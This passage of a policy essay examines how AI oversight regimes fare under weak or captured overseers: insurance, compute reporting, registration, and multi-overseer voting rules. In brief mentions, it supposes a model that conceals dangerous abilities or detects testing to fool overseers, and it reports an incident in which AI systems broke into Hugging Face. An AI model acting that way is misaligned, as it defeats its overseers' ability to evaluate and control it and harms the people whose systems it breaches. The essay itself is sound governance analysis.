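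PIP deceived TÜV, so the case does not prove that TÜV was captured. Weak rules were part of the problem. The court held in 2017 that European law had imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits or examine devices and records, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A French appeals court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

More direct evidence of forum shopping comes from a 2012 sting in which reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found notified bodies willing to help it toward approval. The sting showed that lenient certifiers existed, but not how common they were.

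After the PIP scandal, the European Union required surprise inspections and tightened its checks on notified bodies. The number of notified bodies fell, and the remaining ones could not keep up with demand. Partly for that reason, the EU in 2023 gave manufacturers several more years to get older devices recertified. If an AI authority tolerated lax IVOs for years, removing them all at once might likewise leave too few to meet demand.

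### Insurers in place of hired referees

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that letting developers choose and pay IVOs pushes the IVOs toward leniency. A government could keep IVOs honest only with a body expert enough to second-guess them and independent enough to resist powerful companies. Weil observes that if the government could reliably create such a body, it would have much less reason to use IVOs.

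He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose customers if it overestimated it. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to judge whether a model is safe. Insurers would reprice a policy when a developer started a new frontier training run or made a model available to download.

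Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American company whose safety mark appears on electrical products. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers want the tests to be honest because a faulty product could hurt them. Customers would have less reason to demand honest tests of AI, because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

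An insurer that covered several AI developers might also pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone. LawAI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbors as well as the owner. A homeowner has little reason to pay for the neighbors' protection, but a company that insures the whole street does.

The design works poorly when insurers know too little about AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and often cannot see which models a customer uses or how it controls them. Many are preparing to stop covering AI. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. If the law required developers to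 carry coverage that nobody would sell, insurers would in effect be denying them licenses without publishing a standard or hearing appeals.

Weil replies that insurers covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors without data on past losses, and charged more where they were unsure. But AI coverage is still small. CSIS puts the limit on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of coverage. Insurers also normally rely on only a few customers having large losses in the same year, but the failure of one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

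An insurer's self-interest also stops serving the public when potential losses far exceed what the insurer can pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $1 billion to pay claims. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. A premium based on that loss would reflect only a thousandth of the expected damage.

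Weil accepts that private insurance cannot cover the worst cases. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. Frontier developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government insurance program that would charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. A public overseer or insurer would still have to estimate the danger, so the knowledge problem remains for the harms that matter most. Weil argues that precautions that reduce ordinary claims, such as better security and closer monitoring, also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is plausible for stolen models, but a model that concealed its dangerous abilities might cause no claims until it caused a disaster.

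For ordinary harms, mandatory insurance should hold up better than IVOs under a weak government, because officials can check an insurer's reserves more easily than an IVO's judgment. The two designs can also work together. CSIS recommends licensing IVOs so that insurers know what they are insuring, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) also argues that insurers need a trusted third party to assess catastrophic risks. Weil would let an insurer hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would work for a company that loses money if the evaluation is too generous, up to the limit of what the insurer can pay.

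### What states have tried

California's SB 813 resembled Ball's scheme. It would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session. Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026.

Connecticut went further and enacted a pilot program in May 2026. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check AI models against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm, according to Fathom. Participation is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the program and recommend whether to make it permanent. The pilot begins on July 1, 2027 (BABL AI, 2026), so it has produced no results yet.

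Connecticut's design should survive a lax IVO better than California's would have, because a court can give little weight to an undeserved certificate. Jurors might still trust a state-approved certificate too much. The evaluation will also be difficult because companies that volunteer may already be safer than those that don't, so comparing the two groups would make the IVOs look more useful than they are. A better check would be to have a second IVO retest a random sample of certified models without knowing the first result.

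A voluntary program also lets the most reckless developers stay out. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the House, would instead make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) agrees that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, but says that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally. That is a significant concession from one of the IVO model's main backers, because competition was supposed to make IVOs better than an agency.

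## Compute reporting: what a weak overseer can still do with it

An overseer needs much less skill to run a compute reporting system than to judge a license application or an audit. The main figure in a report is the amount of computing power, or compute, a developer used, and the overseer can check it with simple arithmetic.

### Checking a report without understanding the model

Training a model means performing an enormous number of small calculations, known as operations. The total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast each chip is, what share of that speed it achieves in practice (the utilization), and how long the run lasts:

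operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilization. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold. With 100,000 chips, the developer would reach it in about 29 days.

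An official who knows nothing about how models behave can use this to question a report. If a developer says it ran 100,000 such chips for 60 days and stayed below 10^26 operations, the official can work out that the chips should have performed about twice that many. The developer then has to explain the difference, and it may have a good explanation, such as that most of the chips were serving customers.

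Electricity use provides another check. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a run of 10^26 operations uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours, whether it takes 29 days or 289. The official can compare the developer's report with records from the power company, the chip seller and the owner of the data center. A dishonest developer would need all of these records to match its report, although some of the companies may want to help it. Microsoft, for example, invests in OpenAI and works with it.

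These checks show the largest training run a developer could have carried out, not necessarily the one it did. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that training leaves no unique footprint. He writes that, from outside, training a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on rented computers looks just like forecasting the weather. However, a model of that size could easily fall below the legal thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so training this model on 15 trillion fragments would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make developers within a country more accountable, but he doubts that it can restrain AI development worldwide.

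Governments have made little use of the advantage so far. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that developers report their compute accurately or disclose every relevant run.

### How the rule fails

A fixed reporting threshold soon becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time for frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that only the leading developer crosses today would soon cover many ordinary models. An overseer with a small staff would then have to find the few important reports among many routine ones.

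The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers can make a model more capable without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that other researchers identified: adapting a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. None of the regimes the paper examined attaches a duty to this inference compute.

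OpenAI's o1 models made this weakness obvious in 2024. OpenAI trained them to reason before answering, and they did better when they had more time to do so. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

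Even the compute count is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed runs, or the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate the data. The run crosses the threshold only if the count includes both. If the law doesn't settle this, a self-interested official can include data generation for one company but not for its rival.

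A developer might also split a run among many small clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests responses such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies. All of these take more skill than reading a report, and some would give officials intrusive powers over people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A designer who distrusts the overseer may reasonably prefer to leave some evasion unpunished.

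Even accurate reports are useless if nobody reads them. An overseer can file them away unread for years without any visible failure, and if the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell that it has ignored them.

A hostile official could use compute reports to trade shares on news of a coming model, warn a favored company about its rival's plans, or harass a developer she dislikes with repeated questions about its figures. The harm depends on what the reports contain. A leaked operation count would embarrass a developer, but a leaked description of how it protects its models could help someone steal them.

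### Why people still defend the threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially dangerous. Four of the proposals for international agreements reviewed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would make training illegal above a set number of operations, but their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27.

Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as simple decision rules that narrow an overseer's attention to fewer companies, and accepts that they compromise between what matters and what people can measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting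 the threshold over time, using tests of models' abilities.

This is a good defense of a threshold that only determines who sends a report. If the threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer only has to fill in a form. The defense is much weaker when the same threshold determines who needs a license, because a mistake could then keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one avoid review.

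Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law applying only to models with known dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A compute threshold avoids this problem because developers must know how much compute a training run will use to plan and pay for it.

### Who should set the threshold?

If the legislature writes the threshold into a statute, officials can't move it to help a friend, but they can't correct it either. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

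Winter and Bullock would therefore usually let an agency define a frontier model, since it can change a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill. They acknowledge that this reduces democratic accountability and would limit the agency's authority. From the standpoint of robust political economy, the agency would also need to follow changes in training methods closely, and a captured agency could raise the threshold just before a friendly company's next training run.

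Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead of the model. For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models and that legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily. The overseer also would not have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one, a decision that gives a licensor room for favoritism.

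A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that the split would be easy to notice in such a small industry. But their sample definition covers research aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a weak overseer might struggle to decide which projects qualify. They also concede that a spending rule will miss dangerous models if such models become cheap to build.

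| Threshold | What its authors must know | Who gains discretion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, set by statute | How much compute future dangerous models will need | Whoever interprets the count | Goes stale |
| Operations, set by an agency | How training methods are changing | The agency | Officials can adjust it for friends or against rivals |
| Developer's spending, set by statute | What frontier development costs | Whoever decides which spending counts | Misses cheap dangerous models |

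Spending is probably the best basis for deciding which companies must report when a legislature doubts its overseer. Accountants can check it, and companies already keep the records. The covered companies could then report the compute of their largest runs without anyone deciding which models are dangerous. A low compute threshold for all other developers would catch some of their runs too.

The law could also have experts recommend changes and leave the decision to elected legislators. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year and send recommendations to the legislature (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The legislature can reject bad recommendations, though it can also ignore good ones.

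### How existing duties have fared

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports from companies hosting clusters that had very fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching 10^20 operations per second would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, so a developer with 10,000 chips would be far below the cluster threshold but could still cross the training threshold after 289 days.

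The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a rule requiring regular reports, including the results of safety tests and the measures protecting a model from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent the bureau one email every few months. None of the affected AI companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details and stressed secure handling of the information. Some conservatives objected to basing the rule on the Defense Production Act, an emergency law.

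The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no compulsory federal reporting duty has replaced it. The duty required little work, but it depended on an executive order, so the next president could end it alone. A reporting duty set by statute would be harder to abolish.

The European Union requires compute reporting by law. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model that nobody has reported, and it must publish a list of all such models. The list is a useful safeguard against a weak overseer because journalists and rivals can notice if a well-known model is missing.

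The European threshold is a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so frontier models would cross the European threshold only about 20 months before the American one.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well it will use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose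 models by 2030. If developers expect nobody to read their documents, even a large fine may not deter them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, uses compute mainly to decide whom the law covers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have some duties, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have more. The larger developers must publish their safety policies and send the results of catastrophic-risk assessments to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* notes that these results are due every three months or at another interval the developer chooses, so a developer that would rather not report could choose a long interval. Revenue is also a weaker measure than spending, since a well-funded company with nothing yet to sell could train a very powerful model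 and avoid the stricter duties.

In the law's first serious test, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York and Illinois have nevertheless adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53, still treats which companies to cover as an important open question.

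In November 2026, a state report recommended going much further, with mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law. The announcement also lists SB 813, the state's bill on IVOs, as signed, which contradicts accounts that it failed.

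### Registration and its off-switch

Gillian Hadfield, who helped design regulatory markets and advised on California's November report, would start with a national register of frontier models. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that a government can't regulate models it doesn't know about. Cars, pesticides and companies have to be registered, but frontier models in the United States don't.

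To register, a developer would disclose a model's size, training compute and data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. Registration would not depend on passing any test. Only the government would see the disclosures, and its staff would gain expertise by studying them. Hadfield also wants registration for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If an agent broke a contract, the injured party could use the register to find out whom to sue.

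Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. This should help a weak overseer, since thousands of customers would do some of the enforcement for it. The penalties would also affect foreign developers that want to sell in the country.

But Hadfield would also let the government suspend a model's registration, which would work as an "off-switch" because customers would have to stop using the model. A competent overseer could use this power to stop a dangerous model quickly, but a corrupt or vindictive one could use it to ruin a company, much as critics feared when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Registration with an off-switch is therefore close to a license that the government grants automatically and can take away.

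A legislature can keep most of the benefits without giving the overseer this power. It could let a clerk maintain the register, make registration automatic once a developer has filed the required information, and allow suspension only by a court or for a few days pending review. The public part of the register could list each model, its developer and the filing date, while sensitive details stay confidential. People harmed by a model could then identify its developer even if the overseer never read the filing.

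### Gathering information before making rules

Winter and Bullock make a broader case for starting with information in their proposal for "radical optionality." They think AI may transform society within ten years but that nobody can predict which rules AI will need. They would therefore avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing governments to regulate well. Their program includes reporting duties, public disclosure, whistleblower protection, model testing and expert staff. They argue that building this capacity takes years, and that an unprepared government suddenly facing a dangerous model is likely to react clumsily and too harshly.

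Compute reports can go to an agency or to the public. Agencies can receive secrets that would be dangerous to publish, while public disclosures let academics and other outsiders help with the analysis. Using both also protects against a bad overseer. If an agency is ignorant or captured, outsiders can still analyze the public disclosures, and publishing the less sensitive facts leaves fewer secrets for a corrupt official to sell.

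One objection is that officials with more capacity will find more reasons to intervene. Winter and Bullock respond that elected politicians would supervise them, which is less reassuring if the politicians are also incompetent or self-interested. Winter and Bullock also leave broader emergency powers out of their program because of the danger of abuse, citing the government's dispute with Anthropic. California's experience can support either side. The state gathered information before proposing stronger powers, as radical optionality recommends, but a critic could say that the reporting law prepared the way for a shutdown power within about a year.

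The argument for collecting information before making rules is still persuasive when rules made now would probably be wrong and waiting is fairly safe. It is weaker if the next training run could produce an irreversible disaster, because reporting alone would not stop it. And information keeps options open only if someone can later understand it and has the authority to act on it.

### Compared with licensing

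Reporting holds up better than licensing under most bad overseers. In the 100-model example, an official who ignores every compute report leaves the public's loss at about 300 units, the same as with no regime. A bad licensor can raise that loss if developers stop running their own tests. Developers have less reason to stop testing under a reporting rule, because a receipt for a report does not certify that a model is safe.

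A competent overseer, however, achieves less with reports than with licensing. Suppose it uses the reports to direct outside researchers to the largest new models, and the researchers persuade a developer to hold back one of the three dangerous models it would have released. The loss falls to 200, compared with 59.5 under the competent licensor.

Leaks are the main exception to this graceful degradation. If a thief uses a leaked report to steal and release a dangerous model that developers' tests had kept from release, the loss rises from 300 to 400. The overseer should therefore collect only information it has a specific use for. Operation counts, chip holdings and the developer's name are enough for a basic register, and a legislature can wait to require security details until they can be stored safely.

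An overseer with only reporting powers could not examine a model or delay its release, even if it learned that the developer had begun the largest training run in history. It could warn a court, a legislature or the public, but one of them would have to be willing and able to act.

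## One overseer or several: how their errors combine

A legislature that doesn't trust any single overseer can give several of them power over the same models, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Whether this helps depends on what happens when they disagree. The same three overseers form a strict regime if all of them must approve a model, and a lenient one if any of them can approve it alone.

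### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organizing people who judge projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau approve it. In a polyarchy, two firms judge independently, and a project that one rejects can still go ahead if the other accepts it.

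Let p be the probability that one evaluator approves a particular project. The hierarchy approves it with probability p². The polyarchy approves it with probability

p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

The polyarchy's probability of approving a project is 2p(1 − p) higher than the hierarchy's, whether the project is good or bad. The polyarchy therefore approves more bad projects and rejects fewer good ones.

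The difference, 2p(1 − p), is also the probability that the two evaluators disagree. The systems reach different decisions only when that happens, because the polyarchy then approves the project and the hierarchy rejects it. Which system is better therefore depends on whether the projects they disagree about do more good than harm on average.

Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy whose members can each veto a project accepts the same projects as a hierarchy. Three AI agencies in different capitals may look decentralized, but if each can block a release, a developer needs all three to agree, as in a hierarchy.

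Sah and Stiglitz leave out incentives and assume that evaluators make mistakes independently. Neither simplification is safe for AI oversight, but their model is a good place to start.

### Three overseers and three rules

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees that accept a project if enough members approve it. The same arithmetic applies to AI overseers. Suppose each of three overseers misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

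If all three must approve, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If two approvals are enough, it gets through when exactly two overseers miss the danger or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

The table gives results for honest overseers and for cases where one overseer is either captured and approves everything or obstructive and refuses everything. In each cell, the first figure is the share of dangerous models approved and the second is the share of safe models refused.

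| Overseers | All three must approve | Two of three must approve | One approval is enough | Only one overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.8% / 27.1% | 10.4% / 2.8% | 48.8% / 0.1% | 20% / 10% |
| One approves everything | 4% / 19% | 36% / 1% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| One refuses everything | 0% / 100% | 4% / 19% | 36% / 1% | 0% / 100% |

Requiring all three overseers to approve a model protects the public well from a captured overseer, because a dangerous model is approved only if the other two both miss the danger. But one obstructive overseer can then block every model. If one approval is enough, the obstructive overseer has little effect, but the captured one can get every model approved. Only the two-of-three rule prevents a single bad overseer of either kind from deciding every case.

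Even so, the two-of-three rule with one captured member approves 36% of dangerous models, while one honest overseer working alone approves 20%. A legislature that already has a reliable overseer could make things worse by adding two others and letting any two of the three decide.

Sah and Stiglitz showed that a committee should require more than a majority if a project picked at random would do more harm than good on average, and if members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. Both conditions hold with the costs in the 100-model example, but requiring all three approvals is only slightly better than requiring two. If 5% of models are dangerous, a model that two overseers approve and one refuses has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, which is almost exactly the point at which blocking it becomes worthwhile. The case for requiring all three approvals would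 be much stronger if a dangerous release could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

### When overseers miss the same things

The figure of 0.8% depends on the overseers' mistakes being unrelated. Suppose instead that 5% of dangerous models have a flaw that none of the three can detect. Each overseer still misses 20% of dangerous models overall, so it must miss about 15.8% of the rest. If all three must approve, the share of dangerous models that get through is

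0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ = 5.4%,

almost seven times as high as before. Adding a fourth overseer would reduce it only to 5.1%, while false refusals would rise from 27.1% to 34.4%. The two-of-three rule suffers much less from the shared blind spot, with false approvals rising from 10.4% to 11.4%, because it relied less on the third overseer's independence.

Engineers know this problem well. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which failed in the same way milliseconds later. In another case, more than one of an airliner's three engines failed because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three without the rings that prevent leaks.

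AI overseers, which Downer doesn't discuss, could easily have similar problems. Three overseers might all run the same public test for hacking ability. They might recruit from the same few laboratories and graduate programs, and so share ideas about which dangers are worth looking for. They might all rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model. If the developer leaves out an important experiment, none of them will know to ask about it.

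A very capable model could itself cause the overseers to fail together. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that if a superintelligent AI had authority over people, checks that normally work independently would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to understand and oversee the AI. That situation is different, but the same could happen to three overseers examining a model that can tell when someone is testing it.

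Aviation regulators partly guard against shared errors by requiring airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans to have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. An AI law could similarly forbid overseers to share staff or rely on the same tests. It could also give them different kinds of evidence. One overseer could test the finished model, another could examine training records, and a third could investigate incidents and interview employees. A model that behaved well during tests would then not be enough to deceive all three.

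Such differences help less than the simple multiplication suggests. Downer reports that backups built to different designs add more safety than identical copies, but less than truly independent backups would. Designers with similar training tend to find similar solutions, and an unusual environment can strain very different machines at once.

Several overseers may also have to divide a small pool of experts. Suppose a single overseer employing the best of them would miss only 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 5% of safe ones. With the costs in the 100-model example, three weaker overseers would do slightly better if their mistakes were unrelated and at least two had to approve. With the shared blind spot, the single overseer would do better whichever approval rule the three used.

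### Dividing what each overseer knows

Separating overseers can also make corruption less profitable. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) studies self-interested regulators who might make secret deals with the company they regulate. Splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators can leave each with less discretion to abuse. Under certain conditions, competition between the regulators makes collusion easier to prevent and leaves society better off.

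In a simplified AI example of how that could work, an overseer finds that a model failed a hacking test and offers to hide the result for a bribe. Its silence is worth $30 million to the developer if the model has no other problem. If the model has also failed a biology test, the release will probably be delayed anyway, so silence about the hacking test is worth only $5 million. An overseer that runs both tests knows how much it can demand, but one that runs only the hacking test can't ask for more than $5 million if it wants to be sure the developer will accept. A legislature that rewards overseers for reporting failures would then need to offer just over $5 million, instead of just over $30 million, for an overseer to earn more by reporting the failure than by hiding it.

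Laffont and Martimort's result likewise depends on regulators making safe offers, which the company will accept no matter what it has to hide. A bolder overseer might demand $30 million and risk a refusal. The protection would also disappear if the overseers told each other their results, since each would then know how much its silence was worth to the company.

This creates a difficult choice, because honest overseers would catch more dangers by sharing what they find. The law could require every overseer to deposit its results with a custodian before any of them sees the others' work. They could then compare results, but it would be too late for any of them to take money to hide what it had found.

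Separation has other drawbacks. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that having two regulators reduces the profit a company makes from its private information, but also reduces economic efficiency. In AI, this might mean that developers earn less from concealing problems, but the public gets fewer useful models.

### When more overseers do less work

The calculations so far assume that an overseer works just as hard when others are checking the same model, but it may not. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modeled a politician who decides how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies have their own aims and choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help if none shares the politician's aims. They help less if even one has aims similar to the politician's, and several agencies can then achieve less than one because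 of collective action problems, such as each leaving the work to the others.

Ting also found that a politician may not need extra agencies if she can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. For AI, this suggests giving one overseer a mandate that expires unless the legislature renews it. But a legislature captured by the industry might renew a lax overseer's mandate or let a strict one's expire.

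In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan similarly warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites, as many experts wanted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, could make the sites less secure. Each guard might leave the work to the others, which Sagan calls social shirking. The extra protection might also encourage people to take more risks. And the guards might all fail for the same reason, or one might help the attackers.

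AI overseers could become less careful in the same way, each assuming that the developer or another agency has already found the obvious problems. Developers might also do less of their own testing, as they might under a single licensor.

Whether adding guards improves protection depends on the size of these effects. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's numerical example, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Protection peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn then changed the assumption slightly, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level. Under that assumption, protection rises to almost 100% and stays there for much larger forces. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was closer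 to the truth.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security system with a growing number of guards. The simulation supported Sagan's concerns about shirking and shared failures, but greater risk-taking alone was not enough to make the system backfire.

The danger from shirking also depends on the voting rule. If all three AI overseers must approve, each one's miss rate would have to rise from 20% to 58% before the group approved as many dangerous models as one diligent overseer. If two approvals are enough, the miss rate would only have to rise to 29%. These figures assume the overseers' mistakes remain unrelated.

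Evaluators can sensibly relax their standards somewhat when someone else will check the projects they approve. Sah and Stiglitz found that evaluators in a hierarchy should therefore set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy. This offsets the hierarchy's tendency to refuse too many good projects. A lower bar increases false approvals but reduces false refusals, whereas shirking can increase both.

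A government could measure the difference with an exercise like the mock attacks that Bunn recommends for studying nuclear guards. Researchers would hide a dangerous ability in some test models but not others. The overseers would examine all the models without knowing which were which, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside other overseers. If an agency missed more dangers when it knew others were checking, the legislature would have evidence of shirking.

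Each additional overseer also increases the risk that secrets will leak. If each overseer has a 1% chance per year of leaking the plans that protect a developer's models from theft, the chance that at least one of three overseers leaks them is about 3%. Dividing the tests among the overseers would reduce this risk, since each would need fewer records.

### When one lenient jurisdiction is enough

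Anyone in the world can copy a model that a developer has released for download, so approval in one country can expose people everywhere. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who all care about the common good, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's value and goes ahead if it looks beneficial. If the action is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value decides the outcome.

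In their main example, the action is moderately harmful, and each person has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. The probability that at least one of N people goes ahead is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N.

This is about 50% for four people and more than 80% for ten. Nobody in the group has to be selfish or biased.

If each country's overseer independently misses 20% of dangerous models and approval in one country is enough for worldwide release, a developer that applies in five countries will get a dangerous model approved 67% of the time. With ten countries, that rises to 89%. Forum shopping makes matters worse, because the developer can apply first in the country it expects to be most lenient.

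Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people should be more cautious about acting when others can take the same action. In one version of their model, the best threshold for acting rises from an estimated benefit of 0.54 units with two people to 1 unit with four. An overseer could follow this advice by demanding better evidence when a developer can also apply elsewhere. But an overseer that wants to attract AI companies to its country has the opposite incentive.

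A simpler reform is to make developers disclose every earlier refusal. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous. If one overseer with the error rates above refuses a model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 30%. If a second overseer then approves it, the chance is still almost 9%, well above the 2% at which blocking becomes worthwhile given the costs in the 100-model example. An overseer that doesn't know about the refusal would treat the application as new and could easily approve it. Sah and Stiglitz similarly point out that if firms label the projects they reject, the next firm can judge those projects by a stricter standard.

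Disclosure won't stop a captured overseer from approving the model. Countries could agree that if one of them refuses to approve a model, no one may release it for download until several others have reviewed it. A country could use refusals to delay foreign competitors, so the agreement would need a deadline for the review.

Giving every country a permanent veto would reverse the curse, because whoever most underestimated an action's value would decide whether it went ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this problem arises in any group whose members can each block an action, such as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. If ten honest overseers each had a veto and independently refused 10% of safe models, together they would block about 65% of safe models.

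Some critics think the curse makes unilateral action seem worse than it is. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of restraint. A lone overseer that approves a model may be right if the others are refusing it only to avoid blame. This objection is weaker for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them after a mistaken approval.

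### Does polycentric oversight resist capture?

People often defend polycentric AI governance by arguing that many overseers are harder for an industry to capture than one. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, make a similar argument about attacks on software. They propose supervising AI in finance with many separate modules, some of them AI agents, so that an attacker who takes over a few cannot control the whole system.

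When applied to capture, the argument leaves out the rule for combining the overseers' decisions. Suppose there are n overseers and k of them must approve a model. A developer must capture k overseers to guarantee approval, and a rival must capture n − k + 1 to guarantee refusal. These numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k to make approval harder for a developer to secure makes refusal easier for a rival to secure, unless the legislature also adds overseers.

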